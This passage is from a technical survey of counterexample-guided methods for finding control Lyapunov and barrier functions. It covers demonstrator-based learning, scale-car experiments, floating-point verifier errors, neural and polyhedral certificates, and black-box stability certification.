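They also tested the opposite case, demonstrations without counterexamples, by reimplementing a method of Khansari-Zadeh and colleagues. Each round added 50 random states where V had to be positive. It also added five simulated runs of the MPC, each ten steps long, along which V had to decrease. The program then looked for weights that met all the constraints so far and passed them to the verifier. Over ten attempts per problem, this always succeeded on the bicycle, sometimes on four other problems and never on the remaining three. (The published rate of 45% for one unicycle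 segment cannot come from ten attempts.)

The best random run on TORA needed 535 demonstrations, compared with 19 for the counterexample loop. Running times are harder to compare because the times for random sampling exclude learning and verification. Successful random runs on the unicycle took one to three minutes without those steps, less than the counterexample loop took with them.

The most surprising result came from forward flight, where the counterexample loop found a valid CLF with four demonstrations. Every run with random sampling stopped after 35 to 254 demonstrations because no function in the template was compatible with the data. Demonstrations can remove valid CLFs as well as invalid ones. Random sampling removed all the valid ones, but the counterexample loop made so few queries that one remained.

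Alternating optimization of V and a feedback law solved three of the eight problems and did better than random sampling on the inverted pendulum and TORA. Where possible, Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan started the optimization from the optimal controller for a linearized version of the plant. The text counts four successes rather than three. The fourth is a variant of the bicycle problem with inputs between −5 and 5 instead of −10 and 10, which appears in the manuscript they deposited with the US National Science Foundation. The demonstrator method also solved that variant.

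The linearized unicycle is not controllable, so it provides no such starting point. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan instead started the alternating search from the function their own method had found, but the search still failed to produce a linear or quadratic feedback law. This suggests that the fixed form of the feedback law was the obstacle.

They also compared ways of choosing candidates and counterexamples. On the double bicycle, proposing the Chebyshev centre of the remaining polytope took 759 iterations, compared with 81 for the centre of the largest ellipsoid. Having the verifier find the state with the worst violation, instead of any violation, reduced iterations on every problem but increased the total time. On TORA, the iterations fell from 76 to 36, but the verifier's time per iteration rose from about 4 seconds to 20, and the total from 8 minutes to 14. On the double bicycle,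 the iterations fell only from 81 to 66, and the total rose from 46 minutes to 133. Finding the worst violation is a harder optimization problem than finding any violation, and the verifier was already the slowest part of the loop.

### The model behind the proof

In these experiments, the proof for a certified controller often covered only an approximation of the original mathematical model. The relaxation handles only polynomials, so Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan replaced sines, cosines and fractions with polynomials. For TORA they replaced sin x₃ with a cubic, and for the bicycle they replaced the sine of the heading with a linear function. For the fan in forward flight they replaced 1/v with a straight line at speeds v from 3 to 9. Even the closest straight line is off by 0.03 at both ends of that range, which is more than a quarter of the true value at v = 9. The proofs don't account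 for these errors.

The combinations of thrust and angle that the fan can produce form a sector of a circle. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan also simplified this sector to a polygon inside it. This does not undermine the proof, because the fan can deliver every input that the proof relies on.

The proofs also assume that the controller has access to the full state, and they do not cover how well the controller performs. In simulation, the hovering fan oscillated more under the CLF-based controller than under the MPC. In one bicycle run that started outside the guaranteed region, the CLF-based controller kept the state within the safe set, while the MPC did not.

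In the 2017 version, Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan describe the TORA controller as "formally guaranteed, at least for the model of the system". In the journal version, they call the dependence on a model a key drawback. They hope the controller will still work on the real plant, and point to experiments with a small vehicle.

### Tests on a one-eighth-scale car

Those experiments appear in *Path-Following through Control Funnel Functions* (2018) by Ravanbakhsh, Aghli and colleagues. The vehicle, called the Parkour car, has a 34 cm wheelbase. A laboratory motion-capture system measured its position and orientation, and an on-board computer used the funnel function to calculate the steering and thrust in less than 0.3 milliseconds each time.

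A time-varying funnel requires the car to keep to a schedule, because the reference point moves along the path at a fixed rate. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues made that rate an additional input, with a positive lower limit so the reference point keeps moving forward. If the car falls behind, the controller can slow the reference point instead of forcing the car to catch up. The funnel function V depends on the position along the path instead of on time, and some input must be able to decrease V at the funnel's boundary.

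The added freedom made funnels easier to find. On a 4 m straight path, the search found a path-following funnel but none with a fixed schedule, while on an 8 m one it found both. The choice of coordinates also mattered. In his thesis, Ravanbakhsh reports that the search for a circular path succeeded in a frame aligned with the reference vehicle but failed in what he calls the differential frame.

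The real car followed a circle of radius 1.5 m well at about 1.6 m/s with both kinds of funnel. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues doubled the speed, the search no longer found a fixed-schedule funnel, but it still found path-following funnels at speeds up to 10π, or about 31 m/s. They do not report driving at that speed, which would require a sideways acceleration of v²/r ≈ 658 m/s², about 67 times gravity. The proof is valid for the model, in which the tyres never slip, but no real car could make that turn.

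The car also showed a discrepancy at low speed, when it strayed from an oval path 4 m long and 2 m wide in the tightest bends. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues attributed this to the steering reaching its limit because the model was imprecise. According to the model, the car can turn with a radius of 0.34 m, which should have been enough for the tightest bend, whose radius is 0.5 m.

In the last test the car had to pass an obstacle. The search failed when the target was a ball of radius 0.25 and succeeded with a radius of 0.5, but only with path following. When the car entered the funnel with its position, speed and heading all within the initial set, it stayed inside and reached the end. When it started outside that set, it remained in the safe region in some runs and left it in others. These results match what one would expect from the theorem, but they come from a small number of runs with accurate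 external positioning, and they do not test the controller with a state estimated from the car's own sensors.

### Rounding errors in the verifier

The verifier uses a floating-point semidefinite solver. When the solver had numerical problems, Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan treated its possibly wrong answer as a counterexample. A wrong counterexample, like a faulty demonstration, can at worst make the search fail, and the loop can continue in cases where alternating optimization would stop.

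An error that makes the solver miss a violation is more serious. The verifier accepts a candidate only if exactly one matrix, the matrix of the origin, satisfies the constraints, so a small rounding error can change the answer. The paper does not describe an exact check of the functions that the verifier accepted.

Sankaranarayanan addressed the general problem with two other researchers. Roux, Voronin and Sankaranarayanan (2017), in *Validating numerical semidefinite programming solvers for polynomial invariants*, warn that the results of such solvers are often unreliable. A later talk, Roux's *A Reflexive Tactic for Polynomial Positivity using Numerical Solvers and Floating-Point Computations* (2022), contains an example that is easy to check by hand. A program repeatedly replaces x₁ with x₁x₂ and then x₂ with −x₁. A solver proposed the condition p ≥ 0 as one that each pass preserves, where

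p = 1 + 2.46x₁² + 2.46x₂² − 2.46x₁²x₂² − 0.0000005(x₁⁴ + x₂⁴).

At (10, 1), p is about 3.5. One pass leads to (10, −10), where p is about −24,000. The condition is therefore not preserved, though the solver gave no warning.

It is safer to use the solver only to find a candidate proof. To show that a polynomial is never negative, the solver can find a candidate way to write it as a sum of squares, which a separate program then checks in exact rational arithmetic. Martin-Dorel and Roux (2023), in *ValidSDP*, describe exact checking as simple but computationally demanding, and present a tool that turns numerical results into proofs for the proof assistant Coq. Exact checking can also be difficult because some semidefinite problems have only irrational solutions, so rounding to nearby fractions cannot produce an exact one. Kolmogorov, Naldi and Zapata (2024), in *Certifying Solutions of Degenerate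 Semidefinite Programs*, propose a way to certify that such a problem has a solution, starting from a sufficiently accurate approximation.

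## From 2019 to 2026: learned policies, neural networks and searches without a demonstrator

### Learning the feedback law directly

A plant that a simple feedback law can control may have only complicated control Lyapunov functions, which a small template does not contain. In *Formal Policy Learning from Demonstrations for Reachability Properties*, Ravanbakhsh, Sankaranarayanan and Seshia (2019) therefore searched for the feedback law itself, which they call a policy. Their template computes the input as a weighted sum of chosen functions of the state, such as polynomials and sines. The goal was for every trajectory from an initial set to reach a target set.

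The demonstrator is again an MPC, but it now returns a range of inputs instead of a single one. Let J(x) be the MPC's cost-to-go, the lowest total cost it finds from state x, and let u* be the input it would apply there. The demonstrator accepts every allowed input u with

∇J(x)·f(x, u) ≤ λ ∇J(x)·f(x, u*),

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.1, an input qualifies if it makes J fall at least a tenth as fast as u* does. For the plant dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = u with running cost x₁² + 2x₂² + u², the optimal input is u* = −x₁ − 2x₂ and J = 2x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + 2x₂². At (1, 0), J changes at the rate 2u and u* = −1, so the accepted range is u ≤ −0.1. A policy u = k₁x₁ + k₂x₂ then only has to satisfy k₁ ≤ −0.1, whereas an exact copy of the demonstrator would need k₁ = −1.

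If the plant is affine in the input, these constraints are linear in the policy's weights, and the learner can again propose the centre of the largest ellipsoid. For K weights, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues bound the number of iterations by K ln(Δ/δ) / (−ln(1 − 1/K)) and describe this bound as order K. However, it grows as K², because −ln(1 − 1/K) is close to 1/K. The ellipsoid argument in the Autonomous Robots paper would reduce it to order K.

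A counterexample is now a whole trajectory that misses the target. The program follows the trajectory to a state where the policy's input lies outside the demonstrator's range, and uses that state for the cut. Such a state must exist if the demonstrator is correct, but with a faulty demonstrator, a failing policy's inputs might stay within the range along the entire trajectory, leaving no state to use. The CLF search avoids this problem because its cuts exclude the failed candidate whatever the demonstrator returns.

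The experiments also used a weaker verifier. It ran a million simulations from random starting states and 1,000 rounds of an optimization that searched for starting states where the policy performs badly. If no run failed, the program labeled the policy "likely correct". The abstract refers to formally verified policies, but these tests prove nothing about untested starting states.

For a car with four state variables and two inputs, 16 demonstrations were enough to find a policy that is affine in the state. To test scaling, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used one policy to steer up to four cars that do not interact. With four cars (16 state variables), learning a linear policy with 128 weights took 47 iterations and 28 minutes. Adding a constant term to each input raised the number of weights only to 136, but learning then took almost two hours. The single-car controller also worked in the Webots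 simulator, whose car model is more detailed than the one used for learning.

The other test was the ducted fan in forward flight, this time with its height as a fifth state variable. The search found a policy after 46 demonstrations when the template included the sine and cosine of the fan's angle, and failed after 20 iterations when it did not. Ordinary regression on the MPC's inputs, trained on data from up to 1,000 trajectories, never produced a policy that passed the tests on either plant, partly because the MPC often pushed an input to its limit, so many different states had the same input in the data.

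### Neural networks as templates

Some very simple stable systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function of any degree. Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, a paper first presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2019, used a neural network for V and trained it together with the feedback law. Training minimizes the "Lyapunov risk", which is the average over sample states of

max(0, −V(x)) + max(0, dV/dt),

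plus V(0)². Each term penalizes a violation of one Lyapunov condition. The solver dReal then searches the whole region for a violation and adds any it finds to the samples. If dReal proves that there are none, the functions are valid, apart from a tiny ball around the origin that the check leaves out to avoid numerical trouble.

dReal handles sines and other non-polynomial terms directly, so the proof applies to the original equations and not to a polynomial approximation of them. Chang and colleagues tested the method on drone landing, path following and the balancing of jointed robots. They certified larger regions of attraction (sets of starting states from which the plant converges) than they obtained with linear or polynomial methods. The added expressiveness was mostly in V, since the feedback law was "almost always linear in practice". Training also had to start from the optimal controller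 for the linearized plant, because random starting values rarely led to a good one.

With a neural network, the search loses its termination guarantee. The network's weights enter V nonlinearly, so a counterexample no longer gives a linear cut that excludes the failed weights, but only adds a term to the risk. The function V = 0, for example, violates the conditions everywhere but has zero risk on any set of samples, so new counterexamples would not move the training away from it. Gradient descent can also get stuck at less extreme local minima. A run that finds nothing is therefore no evidence that no suitable function exists, and the number of rounds is unbounded.

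In *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, Dai, Landry, Yang and colleagues (2021) trained a neural controller and a neural Lyapunov function, and used a third network to approximate the plant's dynamics. Because the networks were piecewise linear, they could search for violations with a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. As with the polynomial models, the proof applies to the approximation.

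Later work also uses verifiers built for neural networks. The 2026 tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* explains how to check Lyapunov conditions with a verifier that computes guaranteed bounds on a network's output over whole boxes of inputs. In discrete time, the verifier must show that, for every state in a level set, V is smaller at the next state. The next state then lies in the same level set, so trajectories cannot leave it.

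Mitrai and Tang (2026) point out in *A constrained symbolic regression approach for Lyapunov function discovery* that checking a network can still take a lot of computation. They search instead for a short formula made of arithmetic operations, exponentials and logarithms. Their solver checks each candidate as soon as it fits the sampled trajectories and stops at the first valid one. The method analyses systems that have no input left to choose.

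### Piecewise linear functions

Sankaranarayanan's own later work took a different direction, towards functions simple enough for exact linear conditions. With Guillaume Berger, then a postdoctoral fellow at Boulder, he studied *polyhedral* functions

V(x) = max(c₁·x, …, cₖ·x),

whose level sets are polytopes. Adding pieces makes the template more expressive. For many systems that switch between linear modes, including some with no polynomial Lyapunov function, stability guarantees that a polyhedral one exists. Berger and Sankaranarayanan first considered systems whose switching is already fixed, so the task was to prove stability and not to find a controller.

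In their 2022 paper, Berger and Sankaranarayanan state that deciding whether a function with a given number of pieces exists is NP-hard, even for two pieces. The two-piece case does not fit their definition, which requires V to be positive everywhere except at the origin. Such a function needs at least n + 1 pieces in n dimensions, so no two-piece function qualifies in the plane.

A counterexample does not determine which piece should be largest there, so the 2022 algorithm tries every possibility in a search tree, with one branch per piece. The cutting-plane argument limits the depth of the tree, but the limit is too large to be useful in practice. For six pieces in the plane and a tolerance of 0.01, it allows a depth of 635 and therefore up to 6⁶³⁶ nodes. The actual searches were much shorter, and finding an eight-piece function for a two-variable system took about a minute.

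Berger and Sankaranarayanan (2023), in *Counterexample-guided computation of polyhedral Lyapunov functions for piecewise linear systems*, avoided the branching by letting the number of pieces grow. Each counterexample x gets a piece of its own, cₓ. For a chosen time step τ and a factor γ < 1, the learner requires

c·(x + τv) ≤ γ cₓ·x

for every piece c and every velocity v possible at x. The value of V at x is at least cₓ·x, so these inequalities make V smaller by the factor γ after a straight step of length τ. A further inequality keeps cₓ·x sufficiently positive. All of these conditions are linear in the unknown pieces, so the learner solves a linear program, and no choice of branch remains.

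The user also limits how elongated the level sets may be. These limits bound the number of iterations, and if the method fails, no polyhedral function satisfies the conditions with the chosen parameters. Berger and Sankaranarayanan tested the method on stable systems with two to nine state variables and up to eight modes, and it finished well before reaching the theoretical bound.

### Control without a demonstrator

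When the controller may choose the mode, the learner must also decide which mode should make V fall at each counterexample. Kamali, Berger and Sankaranarayanan (2025), in *Polyhedral Control Lyapunov Functions for Switched Affine Systems*, do not leave this decision to a demonstrator because, they argue, the user must first build one and the search may fail if it does not stabilize the plant. Their method handles plants whose state space consists of polyhedral regions, each with a finite list of modes, and uses mixed-integer linear programs for both halves of the loop.

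The verifier solves a mixed-integer program to find a state x where no mode makes V fall. For each mode j and piece i of V, the program has a variable wⱼᵢ that must be 0 or 1. Setting it to 1 requires that piece i is the largest at x and does not fall under mode j. The program requires at least one such piece for every mode. If it has no solution, then at every nonzero state some mode makes V fall. Any solution is an actual state of the plant, whereas the semidefinite relaxation can return a matrix that corresponds to no state. Because V scales with x, the verifier only needs to search the faces of a box around the origin, which takes two programs per state variable.

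The learner treats the pieces of V as unknowns and the counterexamples as fixed. At each counterexample, 0–1 variables select the largest piece and the mode that must make V decrease. These choices bring back the "or" that the demonstrator had removed. The program grows with every counterexample, and in the worst case the solving time is exponential in the number of counterexamples. This direct version has no known bound on the number of iterations.

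To guarantee that the search ends, Kamali and colleagues replaced the learner's single large program with a tree. Each branch fixes the largest piece and the mode at one counterexample, which leaves only linear inequalities. With six pieces and four modes in a single region, every counterexample creates 24 branches, and a full tree of depth seven has about 4.6 billion leaves. All inequalities include a margin proportional to a number α > 0, which forces the search to end by the same argument as in the May 2015 loop. The proof covers only modes of the form dx/dt = Ax, without a constant term. The margin also excludes functions whose two largest pieces are nearly equal at a counterexample, so an exhausted tree does not rule out such functions.

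### Switching where pieces meet

A valid polyhedral CLF can still give an unstable controller if the controller simply picks the first mode that makes V fall. Suppose two pieces meet along an edge, and three modes change them at these rates:

| Mode | Piece 1 | Piece 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | +2 |
| B | +2 | −1 |
| C | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Where piece 1 is larger, mode A makes V fall but raises piece 2 until the state reaches the edge, where the two pieces are equal. Where piece 2 is larger, mode B drives the state back to the edge. The state then slides along the edge, spending half its time in each mode, and both pieces rise at an average rate of 0.5. Only mode C makes V fall on the edge, but the simple rule selects C only when the state is exactly there, so C never runs for any length of time.

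Kamali and colleagues give each mode a score that changes continuously with the state. The score is the largest τ for which every piece, extrapolated linearly for time τ, would be at least τ² below the current value of V. The controller uses the mode with the highest score. In the example, C scores 0.1. If piece 2 is below piece 1 by an amount s, A scores √(1 + s) − 1, up to a maximum of 1, so the controller switches from A to C once s drops below 0.21, before the state reaches the edge. In general, because the scores are continuous, any mode used arbitrarily close to an edge also makes V fall on the edge. In a simulation with four modes, none of which brings the plant to the origin on its own, this rule stabilized the plant, while the simple rule led to instability.

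### How far the search scales

For that plant, which has two state variables, the direct search found a six-piece CLF in 2.1 seconds and the tree search found another in 1.8 seconds. Kamali and colleagues then generated 20 random plants in each of two, three and four dimensions. Each plant had four modes, none of them stable, and was built to have a quadratic CLF.

| State variables | Solved by direct search (1-hour limit) | Solved by randomized tree search (40-minute limit) |
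|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 3 | 0 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| 4 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The search picks branches at random and stops after 15,000 nodes, so a failed run does not prove that no polyhedral CLF exists. A system with a quadratic CLF may also have no polyhedral one with the allowed number of pieces. Even so, the results show how much the demonstrator had reduced the work of the search. The 2019 method, which used a demonstrator, handled eight state variables, although for a different class of plant and with a quadratic template. Kamali and colleagues suggest bringing the demonstrator back as a source of guesses that the solver can reject.

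### Combining small safety certificates

A safety proof is easier to divide into parts than a stability proof. A *control barrier function* B works like the reach-while-stay certificate without a target. It is negative at the initial states and positive at the unsafe ones, and wherever B = 0 some mode makes B decrease. The union of regions certified by different barrier functions is also safe, because the controller can follow whichever function covers the current state. The minimum of the functions describes this union.

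*Synthesizing Min-Max Control Barrier Functions For Switched Affine Systems* uses this property to keep each search small. The program picks test points outside the unsafe set and looks for a barrier function with two or three pieces around each point. In one example, the unsafe set is the square where both coordinates lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The barrier function for the test point (1, 0) certifies the region where x₁ ≥ 0.74 and x₂ ≤ x₁ + 1, and the one for (−1, 0) certifies its mirror image.

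The tree search is still exponential in the worst case, and the experiments cut it off at a fixed depth. Within that limit, it took just under 15 minutes to find barrier functions for all seven test points of a vehicle model with six state variables and six modes.

### Samples in place of equations

All of these methods need equations for the plant or a trained model of it. In *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis* (2025), Hsieh, Waga and Suenaga of Kyoto University adapted the loop to systems that they can only sample. They certify systems that already have a controller. They can observe the velocity f(x) at any state x they choose, and they assume a known *Lipschitz bound* L, which means that the velocities at two states differ by at most L times the distance between the states.

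If a sample at y has velocity f(y), then at any other state x the rate of change of V is at most

∇V(x)·f(y) + L |∇V(x)| |x − y|.

If this bound is negative, V falls at x even though nobody has sampled the system there. For example, if V = x²/2 in one dimension and a sample at y = 1 has velocity −1, the bound for positive x is x(L|x − 1| − 1). This single sample shows that V falls at every state between 0 and 2 when L = 1, but only between 0.9 and 1.1 when L = 10.

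The verifier divides the state space into triangles (tetrahedra in three dimensions) with samples at their corners, and checks that at every point the bound from at least one corner is negative. It takes new samples only where this check fails. If V does not fall at a new sample, the candidate is wrong and the learner proposes another. Otherwise the verifier uses the sample to form smaller triangles and checks again.

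For the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard two-variable test system, an earlier method by Zhou and colleagues had used nine million evenly spaced samples. Hsieh and colleagues needed 488 according to their results table, or 479 according to their text. They also tested two neural-network controllers from Zhou and colleagues, each for a plant with two state variables. The controller that steers a unicycle along a path took 9,825 samples. The one that balances a pendulum reacts so abruptly that L is around 10,000, and the verifier stopped without success after 78,182 samples. A separate check using the equations showed that the last candidate was valid.

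The method has worked only in two and three dimensions, and the number of samples depends strongly on the size of the region. For one three-variable system, it rose from 1,007 in a ball of radius 1 to 37,675 in a ball of radius 10. Another three-variable system exceeded the limit of 500,000 samples even at radius 1. The method also requires starting the system in any chosen state, which may be expensive or impossible with real equipment. Hsieh and colleagues doubt that it should be extended to designing controllers, because they suspect a search driven by counterexamples would produce barely stable ones.
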